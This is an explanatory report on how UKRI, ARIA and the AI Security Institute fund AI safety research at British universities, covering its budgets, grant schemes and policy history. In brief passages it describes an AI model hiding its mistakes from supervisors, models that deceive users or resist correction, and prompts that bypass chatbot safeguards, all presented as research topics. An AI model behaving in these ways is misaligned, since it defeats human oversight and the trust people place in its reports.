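# UK public funding for AI safety research at universities: UKRI, ARIA and the AI Security Institute

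## Which public bodies pay for AI safety research at British universities?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults, misuse or the way people build them into society. Three public bodies fund it at British universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains the country's research councils, is by far the largest. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a smaller funder, separate from UKRI, that backs high-risk research. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body inside government that tests advanced AI models and makes grants to outside researchers.

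Until July 2026, all three came under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government then broke up. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and science went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). BIST now sponsors UKRI, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026). The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention ARIA, but ARIA's work falls within the science and innovation brief that BIST took over. Most of the current programmes and budgets date from DSIT's time.

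### The dual support system

Public research money reaches UK universities by two routes, known together as the dual support system. One is the block grant, which goes to a whole university, mostly by formula. In England, Research England, a part of UKRI, pays it; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own funding bodies. The main English block grant, quality-related research (QR) funding, depends on the volume and relative cost of a university's research and on its results in the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment. The other is the project grant. Researchers submit proposals to a research council, which sends them to expert reviewers and funds the best.

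A research council pays up to 80% of a project's full economic cost (fEC), which is its whole cost to the university, including buildings, central services and academics' time. Universities can use their block grants to cover the rest, so both routes can fund the same project.

In the financial year 2021–22 the research councils awarded £2.3 billion in competitive project grants to English universities, while Research England allocated £2.1 billion. Ministers set the balance at 64 pence of Research England money for each pound of research council money, though that pound covers more than grants to English universities. DSIT kept this ratio for 2025–26, and Research England has told universities that the balance holds for 2026–27. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), an advocacy group, picked out two figures from UKRI's longer-term plans, £8.9 billion for QR funding and £3.3 billion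 for applicant-led research, in which academics choose the topic.

Totals compiled from project awards leave out AI safety work paid for from the block grant. Universities may spend this grant as they see fit, and UKRI does not expect them to copy its formula when they divide the money internally. A computer science department can pay a lecturer who works on AI safety out of QR funds, and no funder will record that salary as AI safety spending.

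### Who chooses the projects

The government decides how much UKRI gets. UKRI submits a plan for each Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years. UKRI's ministry considers the plan as part of its own bid, and the Cabinet makes the final allocation. UKRI then recommends to the BIST Secretary of State how to divide the money, according to UKRI's *Our organisation*. In the latest round, DSIT gave UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

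Under the Haldane principle, which UKRI (2025) restated in its budget explainer, researchers judge one another's proposals through peer review, independently of government, and ministers do not choose individual projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven disciplinary research councils, leads on AI. Its executive chair, Charlotte Deane, is also the senior official responsible for UKRI's whole AI programme. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business, runs some competitions that universities can also enter.

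UKRI still shapes the field by choosing what to invite proposals on. In its AI strategic framework, UKRI promises over £1.6 billion for the AI sector and sets out six priority areas, including "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", but gives no separate sum for that area. Funding has also become harder to trace by council. *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that UKRI has stopped confirming an overall settlement for each council and now divides its budget by purpose. The article put funding for AI research at almost £400 million a year by 2030.

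ARIA instead appoints programme directors, and in ARIA's *Our approach to funding* (2024) its chief financial and operations officer, Antonia Jenkinson, described giving them the "space and freedom to direct their research". A director publishes a thesis about what a programme should achieve, then looks for teams to carry it out, and can change the thesis along the way. The AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and is directed by Nora Ammann, who took over from its founder, David "davidad" Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme narrowed its focus in May 2026 to a mathematical toolkit and its use in cybersecurity. A university team that fitted the old thesis would not necessarily fit the new one, however good its science. ARIA's board oversees strategy, and the agency answers to Parliament's select committees and the National Audit Office.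 According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*, ARIA's total budget will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029–30.

Government staff at AISI are closely involved in choosing which research to fund. Applicants to its Challenge Fund who pass the first stage rework their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute before the final decision, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. For an earlier scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, EPSRC and Innovate UK led the review but AISI made the final decision, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. This involvement speeds up funding and keeps research close to what government needs to know, but it gives academics whose questions do not interest the institute little reason to apply.

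Grants are also only part of AISI's work. The government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocated £240 million to the institute over the spending review period. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP article published in The Straits Times in October 2026, reported a further £120 million from the autumn Budget. Both sums cover the whole institute, including its own staff and model testing, so neither shows how much goes to university research.

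### What counts as AI safety research

Funders and researchers use five overlapping labels for the work.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and remain under human oversight. For example, a university project might train a model to please its supervisors and then test whether it has learned to hide its mistakes from them. The field extends well beyond computer science. The subjects of AISI's alignment grants include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

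*AI assurance* means showing, with evidence others can check, that an AI system meets stated requirements. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes an Oxford project, led by Alessandro Abate, on the formal certification of AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

ARIA funds a project by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on "supermartingale certificates", which are used in *formal verification*. This is the strictest form of assurance, because it mathematically proves that a system satisfies a written specification. A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises as a random process runs. Suppose a controller has a supermartingale that is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every dangerous state. The probability that the controller ever enters a dangerous state is then at most 1%. The supermartingale serves as a certificate, which anyone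 can check without repeating the search that found it. Giacobbe's project applies the idea to temporal logic, a notation for requirements on behaviour over time, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response".

*AI security research* deals with misuse of AI, attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with them. For example, a group might look for prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, then build safeguards that block those prompts.

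*Systemic AI safety* is work on protecting the institutions and infrastructure where people deploy AI, rather than changing the models. For example, an economics department might model what happens to a financial market when most of its traders rely on the same AI system.

The total for "AI safety" depends heavily on which of these are counted. A count of alignment funding alone would start with AISI's Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million. Adding AISI's two smaller schemes, with announced budgets of £8.5 million and £5 million, makes about £40 million. The £59 million for Safeguarded AI, most of which is for verification and assurance, brings the total to just under £100 million, excluding research council grants. A very loose definition could include much of UKRI's £1.6 billion, since under Deane's framework all UKRI-funded AI projects are expected to develop AI responsibly.

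Individual programmes can also fall under more than one label. The Challenge Fund covers safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, so its whole budget can't be assigned to one category. Safeguarded AI now uses formal proof to defend software against attack, which could count as assurance or security. It has also paid for work that many would call alignment, such as Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, which is not a university. Official descriptions of alignment vary too. The government's grant listing for *The Alignment Project* refers to systems that act as we intend, "without unintended or harmful behaviours". In a later announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers referred to making sure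 AI systems work as they are supposed to, which could also cover ordinary software testing.

Totals for this funding can also count the same money twice. UKRI and ARIA both belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, so part of its money may already appear in their own budgets. Responsible AI UK, a UKRI programme, estimates in its annual report that its work has brought in at least £3 million of further money, some of it from other research grants, but gives no breakdown (RAi UK, 2025). Adding that sum to a list of those grants would count some of the money twice.

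### Budgets, awards and spending

A budget is the money a funder announces for a programme, an award is the money it promises to a named recipient, and spending is the money it has paid out. Press coverage often doesn't distinguish between them, though the amounts can differ greatly.

Announced budgets can differ from the amounts later awarded. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants had an announced budget of £8.5 million (BABL AI, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, 2024), but the institute then made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for machine learning work, but later cancelled that part of the programme, as the archived call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* shows. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million by February 2026, including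 £5.6 million from OpenAI, the American AI company. Its funding is therefore not all public, and its first 60 projects came from eight countries, not only Britain.

UKRI's budgets and spending can be hard to compare. DSIT warned that the figures in its research plans would not necessarily match what it had spent by the end of each year, and UKRI reports its budgets in one document and its spending in another, its annual report. The National Audit Office found that DSIT spent £15.5 billion in 2025–26, 64% of it (about £9.9 billion) through UKRI. UKRI's budget for 2026–27 is £9.2 billion, which Times Higher Education described as an above-inflation rise of 4.6% because it compared the figure with another budget rather than with spending. UKRI also runs programmes for other departments, which may explain part of the gap.

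Public money can reach a university as a grant or a contract. A grant supports research that the university has proposed, subject to conditions, while a contract buys a specified piece of work that the university must deliver. ARIA (2024) said in a tender notice for Safeguarded AI that it expected to use both. In practice, a grant can work much like a contract. AISI pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, so the university has to spend the money before claiming it.

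### The main streams

ARIA's awards are much larger than AISI's, though most of its published figures are what it expected to award in a call, not what each team received. For the teams building the Safeguarded AI software, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed £14.2 million for three to six teams, an average of £2.4 million to £4.7 million each. A smaller call, for research on how people and institutions would use the tools, had £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The current cybersecurity call in ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building software with machine-checked proofs of its security.

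Among AISI's schemes, the Alignment Project makes the largest awards. Applications have closed. Ministers had promised a second round, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The budgets for AISI's two smaller schemes come from press reports of their launches; the Challenge Fund's is from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. All the other figures in the table come from the funders themselves or, for two of the ARIA calls, from Innovate UK Business Connect. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some funding more than once.

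| Funder | Programme | Announced budget | Usual award | Start | Source of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, with EPSRC in the lead | All funding for the AI sector; safety has no separate figure | Over £1.6 billion | Varies by call | 2026 | UKRI |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | About £0.6 million to £4.7 million, as expected averages by call | 2024 | ARIA |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity, a call within the programme above | £20 million | About £2.5 million to £3.5 million | 2026 | ARIA |
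| AISI | Systemic AI Safety Grants (closed) | £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 2024 | BABL AI |
| AISI | Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | 2025 | Government Technology |
| AISI and partners, some of them private | The Alignment Project (closed) | £15 million at launch, later £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 2025 | *The Alignment Project*; AI Security Institute |

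## How did AI safety become something the British government funds?

Every programme in the table above began in 2024 or later, but the policy behind AISI's grants dates from spring 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for the government team that is now AISI. Ministers have since renamed the team three times and moved it to another department. It opened its first grant scheme for outside researchers in May 2024, and grants are still a small part of its budget.

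| Date | Decision | Money announced | Could universities apply for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | No |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | 2024–25 funding to continue each year to 2030; no figure given | No |
| May 2024 | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £8.5 million | Yes, in competition with businesses, charities and public bodies |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | No sum for safety | – |
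| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (new name) | None | – |
| March 2025 | Challenge Fund | £5 million | Yes, in competition with applicants worldwide |
| April 2025 | AISI's budget for 2025–26 | £66 million | Only through AISI's grants |
| June 2025 | Spending Review settlement for AISI | £240 million | Only through AISI's grants |
| October 2026 | Extra Budget money for AISI, as AFP reported | £120 million | Only through AISI's grants |

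### The Taskforce and its £100 million

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it £100 million in start-up money on 24 April. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge amounts of data for use in many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* gave mainly economic reasons for the funding. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in the technology and public services to use it, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety mattered because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

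The money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", so university researchers had nothing to apply for. The same announcement mentioned a separate sum of about £900 million for a new supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI researchers. One of the resource's machines, Isambard-AI, is at the University of Bristol, and according to Hogarth (2023), the taskforce helped Bristol and DSIT set it up. Safety researchers are only some of its users, though, so the cost can't count as safety funding.

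The taskforce's purpose changed over the summer. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, as its chair, and the UK government announcement of his appointment linked the job to a global summit on AI safety that Britain was about to host. Hogarth found just one specialist in frontier AI (the most advanced models) working at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, for instance whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. That month ministers still told MPs, in a statement on the UK Parliament website, that the £100 million was for helping Britain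 adopt safe AI.

The taskforce spent much of its early effort on hiring. Within 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them, and by the end of October Hogarth put the figure at 150 years. Some came from universities, including Yarin Gal, who became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, who led an alignment group at Cambridge and helped to plan the research programme. The partners the taskforce named in September were non-profits, such as ARC Evals and RAND, and a cybersecurity company, Trail of Bits. None was a university, so British academics came into contact with the taskforce mainly by going to work for it.

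The taskforce's spending is hard to trace from outside government. The taskforce was part of DSIT, so its spending was included in the department's annual accounts, under the same Treasury controls as other DSIT spending.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. World leaders and the largest AI companies agreed there that the risks of advanced AI were significant and that testing was important, according to the AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit*. The government used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

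DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments, companies and academics. The institute would not be a regulator. DSIT's policy staff kept the rest of the taskforce's brief, which was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities.

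This division casts doubt on DSIT's claim in the same paper that Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". DSIT cited the initial £100 million, but ministers had announced that money seven months earlier for infrastructure and procurement, and part of the remit it funded had by then moved elsewhere. DSIT did not say in the paper how much of the money had gone to safety.

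DSIT also promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. The paper gave no figure for that level. The money would come from the government's research and development (R&D) budget, which also pays for UKRI and ARIA. Totals for public R&D therefore include AISI, even though it spends most of its money on its own work.

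Universities got few firm promises, and DSIT said nothing about grants. The institute would partner with leading academics, bring outside researchers together, and concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do. It would also have priority access to the AI Research Resource, including the machine at Bristol.

The paper's definitions became important later. DSIT defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological, social or economic. It used "AI security" to mean only the protection of AI systems from attackers. The institute would begin by testing for four problems: AI helping people with harmful aims, damage to society (including bias and discrimination), weak safeguards, and loss of human control.

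### The first grants

The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. That month Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, with a wider agenda. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* listed innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety. On the first day, 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed closer cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The statement set out principles but did not create a fund.

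The next day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on systemic AI safety. The aim was to help society withstand the risks of AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Researchers in any field could apply if they were based in Britain and had a host organisation to receive the money. DSIT (2024) said the host could be a university, business, civil society organisation or part of government. DSIT reserved no share for universities, though they could in principle have won the whole sum. The £8.5 million was about a twelfth of what the government had put into the taskforce a year earlier.

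Labour won the general election in July and kept the scheme. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the new government would release the money in phases. The first was worth £4 million, according to Quinn, a journalist at the Scottish technology news site DIGIT. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country". The Conservatives had made much the same case for the taskforce in April 2023.

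### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Kyle had also commissioned a plan for AI as a whole from Matt Clifford, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had advised ministers on setting up the taskforce, served as vice-chair of its advisory board and represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit.

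His plan, published by the government on 13 January 2025 as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), contains 50 recommendations, most of them about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI. Three bear directly on public money for safety research:

- Recommendation 23 was to "continue to support and grow" AISI, so that it could expand its research on model testing, foundational safety and society's resilience to AI. Clifford argued that AISI gave Britain influence abroad and needed further investment to stay attractive to the best researchers.
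- Recommendation 29 was to invest "significantly" in new assurance tools, partly through "an expansion to AISI's systemic AI safety fast grants programme". It also called for government-backed tools to check that AI systems work as their makers claim.
- Recommendation 30 was to consider how the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, could do more for cutting-edge research and for the government's own aims.

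Only recommendation 29 mentioned grants, and Clifford placed it under assurance, as a way to increase "trust and adoption". None of the three mentioned alignment by name, although foundational safety could include it. Universities stood to gain more directly from recommendation 22, which proposed 15 new Turing AI Pioneer Fellowships and funding for 25 more fellows on two existing schemes. Those fellowships cover all kinds of AI research.

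The government replied the same day, recommendation by recommendation, in DSIT's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It agreed to all four but promised no money. AISI's funding would depend on the next Spending Reviews. Clifford had asked for significant investment in grants, but DSIT said only that it would "seek to prioritise additional funding" for the systemic safety programme. It promised to work with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute on expanding the fellowships by 2026–27.

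DSIT also said the government intended to make AISI a statutory body. This would require Parliament to pass a law setting out the institute's purpose, which a minister could not easily change alone. Five months later Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described AISI as a directorate of DSIT. The government moved it to the Cabinet Office in the reorganisation of July 2026.

### From safety to security

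On 14 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement included no new money for the institute or for grants.

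Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the new name as a better reflection of the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, explaining that other parts of DSIT would handle bias through the department's assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly.

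Others read the change differently. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025), a report in Fortune, presented it as a retreat from safety and noted that the government had signed an agreement with the AI company Anthropic at the same time. AI Now, an American research institute, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

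The 2023 documents give some support to both sides. Three of the taskforce's first seven advisers came from national security, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons was among the first things the institute planned to test for. But DSIT's original plan also listed biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" among the harms the institute would test for, and tools to find bias in training data among the research it might do. Kyle's claim that the priorities had always been the same does not fit that plan, although a plan is weak evidence of how the staff spent their time.

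Meyer's headline goes too far in the other direction. Both of Kyle's parliamentary texts cite a warning in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Risk from the models themselves is the loss of control that DSIT had listed in 2023, and it is central to alignment research. An academic studying whether AI models deceive their users could still expect AISI to be interested, while one studying discrimination by AI systems had more reason to seek funding elsewhere.

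The change also gave "security" a much wider meaning. DSIT's 2023 definition covered only attacks on AI systems, but Kyle used the word for weapons, crime and dangerous behaviour by models, all of which DSIT had previously called safety. The labels on AISI's programmes are therefore a poor guide to whether its research money moved between subjects.

The first scheme under the new name was the Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million. DSIT invited researchers and non-profit organisations from anywhere in the world to apply, so British universities faced more competition than they had for the systemic safety grants.

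### The 2025 Spending Review

DSIT published its research budgets for 2025–26 in April 2025. AISI received £66 million, about 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion R&D budget, while ARIA received £184 million and EPSRC £640 million. AISI's £66 million had to cover staff, testing and grants. Paying out the whole Challenge Fund in that one year would have taken less than 8% of AISI's budget.

In June the Spending Review gave AISI £240 million. According to Civil Service World, this was part of £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan. Barker (2025) reported in *Spending Review* that the £2 billion covered the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the £240 million covers the same period, it comes to £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025–26 even before inflation.

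AISI's settlement probably covers four years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30, and it counted R&D, which is the budget AISI's money comes from, as capital. A three-year settlement would be worth £80 million a year.

Ministers nevertheless described the settlement as a way for the institute to grow. In its progress report on the Action Plan, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), DSIT said that the £240 million would "expand work on frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience". If the money covers four years, any expansion would have to be paid for from savings or by other funders.

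Other parts of the settlement grew much faster. ARIA's budget is due to more than double between 2025–26 and 2029–30, although only a small part is for AI safety. The government also allocated up to £500 million, about twice AISI's settlement, to a new Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. This returned to one of the taskforce's original aims from April 2023, which AISI dropped when it became a safety institute. By August 2026 the unit was offering British firms £100 million in a single competition, as much as the taskforce's entire start-up funding, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

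Most of the settlement's research money for universities will go through UKRI. According to a ministerial letter published by the UK Parliament, over £14 billion of the government's £86 billion for R&D will go through UKRI to curiosity-driven research and £8 billion to government priorities. Neither figure shows how much is for AI safety.

### Decisions since the Spending Review

AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, opened in 2025. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* listed ARIA, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several charitable funders among the project's backers.

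The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) three grant schemes had budgets of about £40 million in all. That is roughly 13% of the £306 million the government had allocated to the institute for 2025–26 to 2029–30, if the Spending Review money covers four of those five years. The real share is probably lower, because AISI did not award the full budget for systemic safety and its partners paid for part of the Alignment Project. British universities' share is lower still, because some grants went to overseas researchers and businesses. New schemes before 2030 would raise the overall share. In June 2026 AISI's website still listed its grant funding as over £15 million, a figure that appears to predate the growth of the Alignment Project.

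The government's January 2026 progress report also covered recommendation 29. DSIT had set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round due that spring, and was backing a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the national standards laboratory. Both were meant to help create a British market for assurance services. The report did not mention expanding the systemic safety grants, the one part of the recommendation that would have added to an existing scheme open to universities. It said AISI had over 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

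If the government spreads the extra £120 million from the autumn 2026 Budget over the same four years, AISI's average budget will rise to £90 million a year, about a third more than in 2025–26.

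## What do the research councils fund, and how much of it is safety research?

The research councils were paying universities to study trustworthy AI well before the government set up its taskforce in 2023. They seldom call the work AI safety. Most of it concerns whether people can rely on a particular kind of system, such as a drone or a tool that summarises medical records, and none of the councils' large programmes is mainly about alignment.

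The table lists the main investments, with the sums that funders announced or awarded rather than what universities have spent.

| Programme | Sum | Start | Who leads it | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral training centres in AI | £100 million for 16 centres, then £117 million for 12 | 2019 and 2024 | For safety: King's College London with Imperial, and York | Two centres have safety in their names |
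| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | £33 million | 2020 | Southampton, with research teams at six other universities | Assurance, security, law and public trust |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million, later £35 million | 2023 | Southampton | Auditing AI and using it responsibly |
| EPSRC AI hubs | £80 million for nine hubs | 2024 | UCL, Oxford, Edinburgh, Bristol and others | No hub devoted to safety |
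| Alan Turing Institute core grant | £100 million over five years | 2024 | The institute | No separate figure |
| Fundamental AI labs | Up to £60 million over six years | 2026 | UCL and Oxford | No separate safety strand |

### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

UKRI put £33 million into making autonomous systems trustworthy, according to its *New Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects launched*. It uses "autonomous systems" for technologies, from software to robots, that make decisions with varying levels of human control and can change their behaviour as they learn. The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, a UKRI budget for cross-disciplinary research, and EPSRC ran the programme.

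Southampton led a central hub with Nottingham and King's College London from September 2020. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* lists £11.7 million for the hub, including £4 million for small starter projects, and £3 million for each of seven research teams, or "nodes". The sum, £32.7 million, matches UKRI's total.

UKRI launched six of the nodes together:

- Bristol studied functionality, meaning whether a system does its job properly.
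- York studied resilience.
- Leicester studied verifiability, or how to check that a system behaves as required.
- Lancaster studied security. Its team looked for ways to protect networked systems whose surroundings and uses keep shifting, according to Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*.
- Heriot-Watt studied trust.
- Edinburgh studied governance and regulation.

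UKRI ran a separate call on responsibility, a theme in the original plan. UKRI offered up to £3 million for up to four 30-month grants, and wanted social scientists and humanities scholars to work on them alongside engineers.

Going by these themes, about £9 million went to assurance (functionality, resilience and verifiability) and £3 million to security. About another £9 million went to trust, governance and responsibility, mostly for questions about people and law. The split is rough because the nodes were multidisciplinary and the hub's own money could go to any theme. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* described the standard the hub wanted, which combined systematic assurance and certification with the judgement of users, industry and the public.

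The programme began two years before ChatGPT and focused mainly on machines with a defined job. Its application areas included healthcare, finance, defence and self-driving vehicles, and the hub's partners included BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). An engineer can list what a delivery drone must never do and test it against that list. A general-purpose language model has no single job, so it is much harder to say in advance what counts as a failure. The programme's methods therefore apply more readily to AI built into a machine than to the models that AISI tests.

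### Responsible AI UK

UKRI's next large investment, Responsible AI UK, covered a broader range of AI. UKRI announced it on 14 June 2023 as part of a package of more than £50 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023). Southampton again leads, with Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI, as chief executive. UKRI gave the programme £31 million and says it will run for four years, but King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes it as a five-year programme.

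About a third of the money went to three "keystone" projects, each worth about £3.5 million. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes them:

- At Northumbria, Marion Oswald's project studies AI in law enforcement. Police may pass on an AI tool's output as if it were certain, and a court may then rely on it. The project is developing a framework for handling that uncertainty.
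- At Queen Mary, University of London, Maria Liakata's project studies the limits of large language models in medicine and law, where judges may already use them to summarise cases.
- At Glasgow, Simone Stumpf's project is building tools that let people with no background in AI take part in audits, looking for bias and for "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

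UKRI added £4 million, which brought the programme to £35 million. The extra money included £750,000 to bring public opinion into AI research and policy, and £650,000 for the Productivity Institute to study what would encourage firms to adopt responsible AI.

The programme's smallest awards are about £18,000 each. In January 2026 it shared close to £200,000 among 11 collaborations, according to RAI UK (2026). One team is evaluating software that listens to hospital consultations and writes up the notes. Another is studying AI's effect on the gender pay gap. A Warwick group is working on national AI governance with partners that include Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

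RAI UK said at the same time that it had put over £17 million into projects, up from the £13 million UKRI reported in 2024. After two and a half years, about half of the £35 million had gone to projects. The rest presumably covers the network's staff, its work with policymakers and regulators, and later awards.

The Queen Mary and Glasgow projects test whether language models are reliable and fair, so they fit the definition of assurance, and the Northumbria project is close to systemic safety. All three concern AI that people already use. None examines whether a more capable model might deceive its users or resist correction, which are central questions in alignment research. Researchers could have argued that such work was "responsible AI", but the programme's calls did little to encourage it. The four themes for the January grants were sustainability, skills, engineering, and the costs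 and benefits of deployment.

The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds related work through Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). According to UKRI, its fellows work inside government departments and at Ofcom, the communications regulator, on subjects including AI regulation and safety. The British Academy pays part of the cost.

### Hubs, doctoral centres and the Turing Institute

EPSRC's largest recent commitment to university AI groups is the £80 million it announced in February 2024 for nine research hubs, an average of just under £9 million each. Three hubs work on the mathematics and computing behind AI. The other six work on generative models and on uses of AI in fields such as chemistry, electronics and healthcare.

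None of the hubs is dedicated to safety, though parts of their research bear on it. The healthcare hub, which Edinburgh leads, studies cause and effect. A diagnostic tool that has learned only correlations can fail when used on a different group of patients. Newcastle's hub studies how AI running on local devices copes with cyberattacks and poor data. EPSRC did not divide the £80 million in a way that shows what share goes to such work.

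Doctoral training centres fund PhD students rather than specific research projects. Each centre recruits several yearly groups of students, who train together and then choose research topics with their supervisors. UKRI funded 16 AI centres in 2019 and 12 more in a second round that began in 2024. Two of the 28 have safety in their names.

The first is the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. It concentrates on symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit rules and models of the world. This makes the system's behaviour easier to inspect and verify than that of a neural network, whose knowledge is spread across millions or billions of numbers. The second is York's centre in "lifelong safety assurance" for AI-enabled autonomous systems, known as SAINTS. A robot that keeps learning after its release can start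 to behave in ways its original safety tests did not cover, so the evidence for its safety needs to be updated throughout its life.

If each centre received the average for its round, the two together got about £16 million, a sizeable sum for a small field. The funding also lasts longer than most grants. Other centres, such as Bath's on accountable and transparent AI, train some students in related subjects.

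EPSRC's current core grant to the Alan Turing Institute is worth £100 million over five years from 2024 and supports the institute as a whole. The institute's safety-related work includes the AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations understand and shape technical standards for AI.

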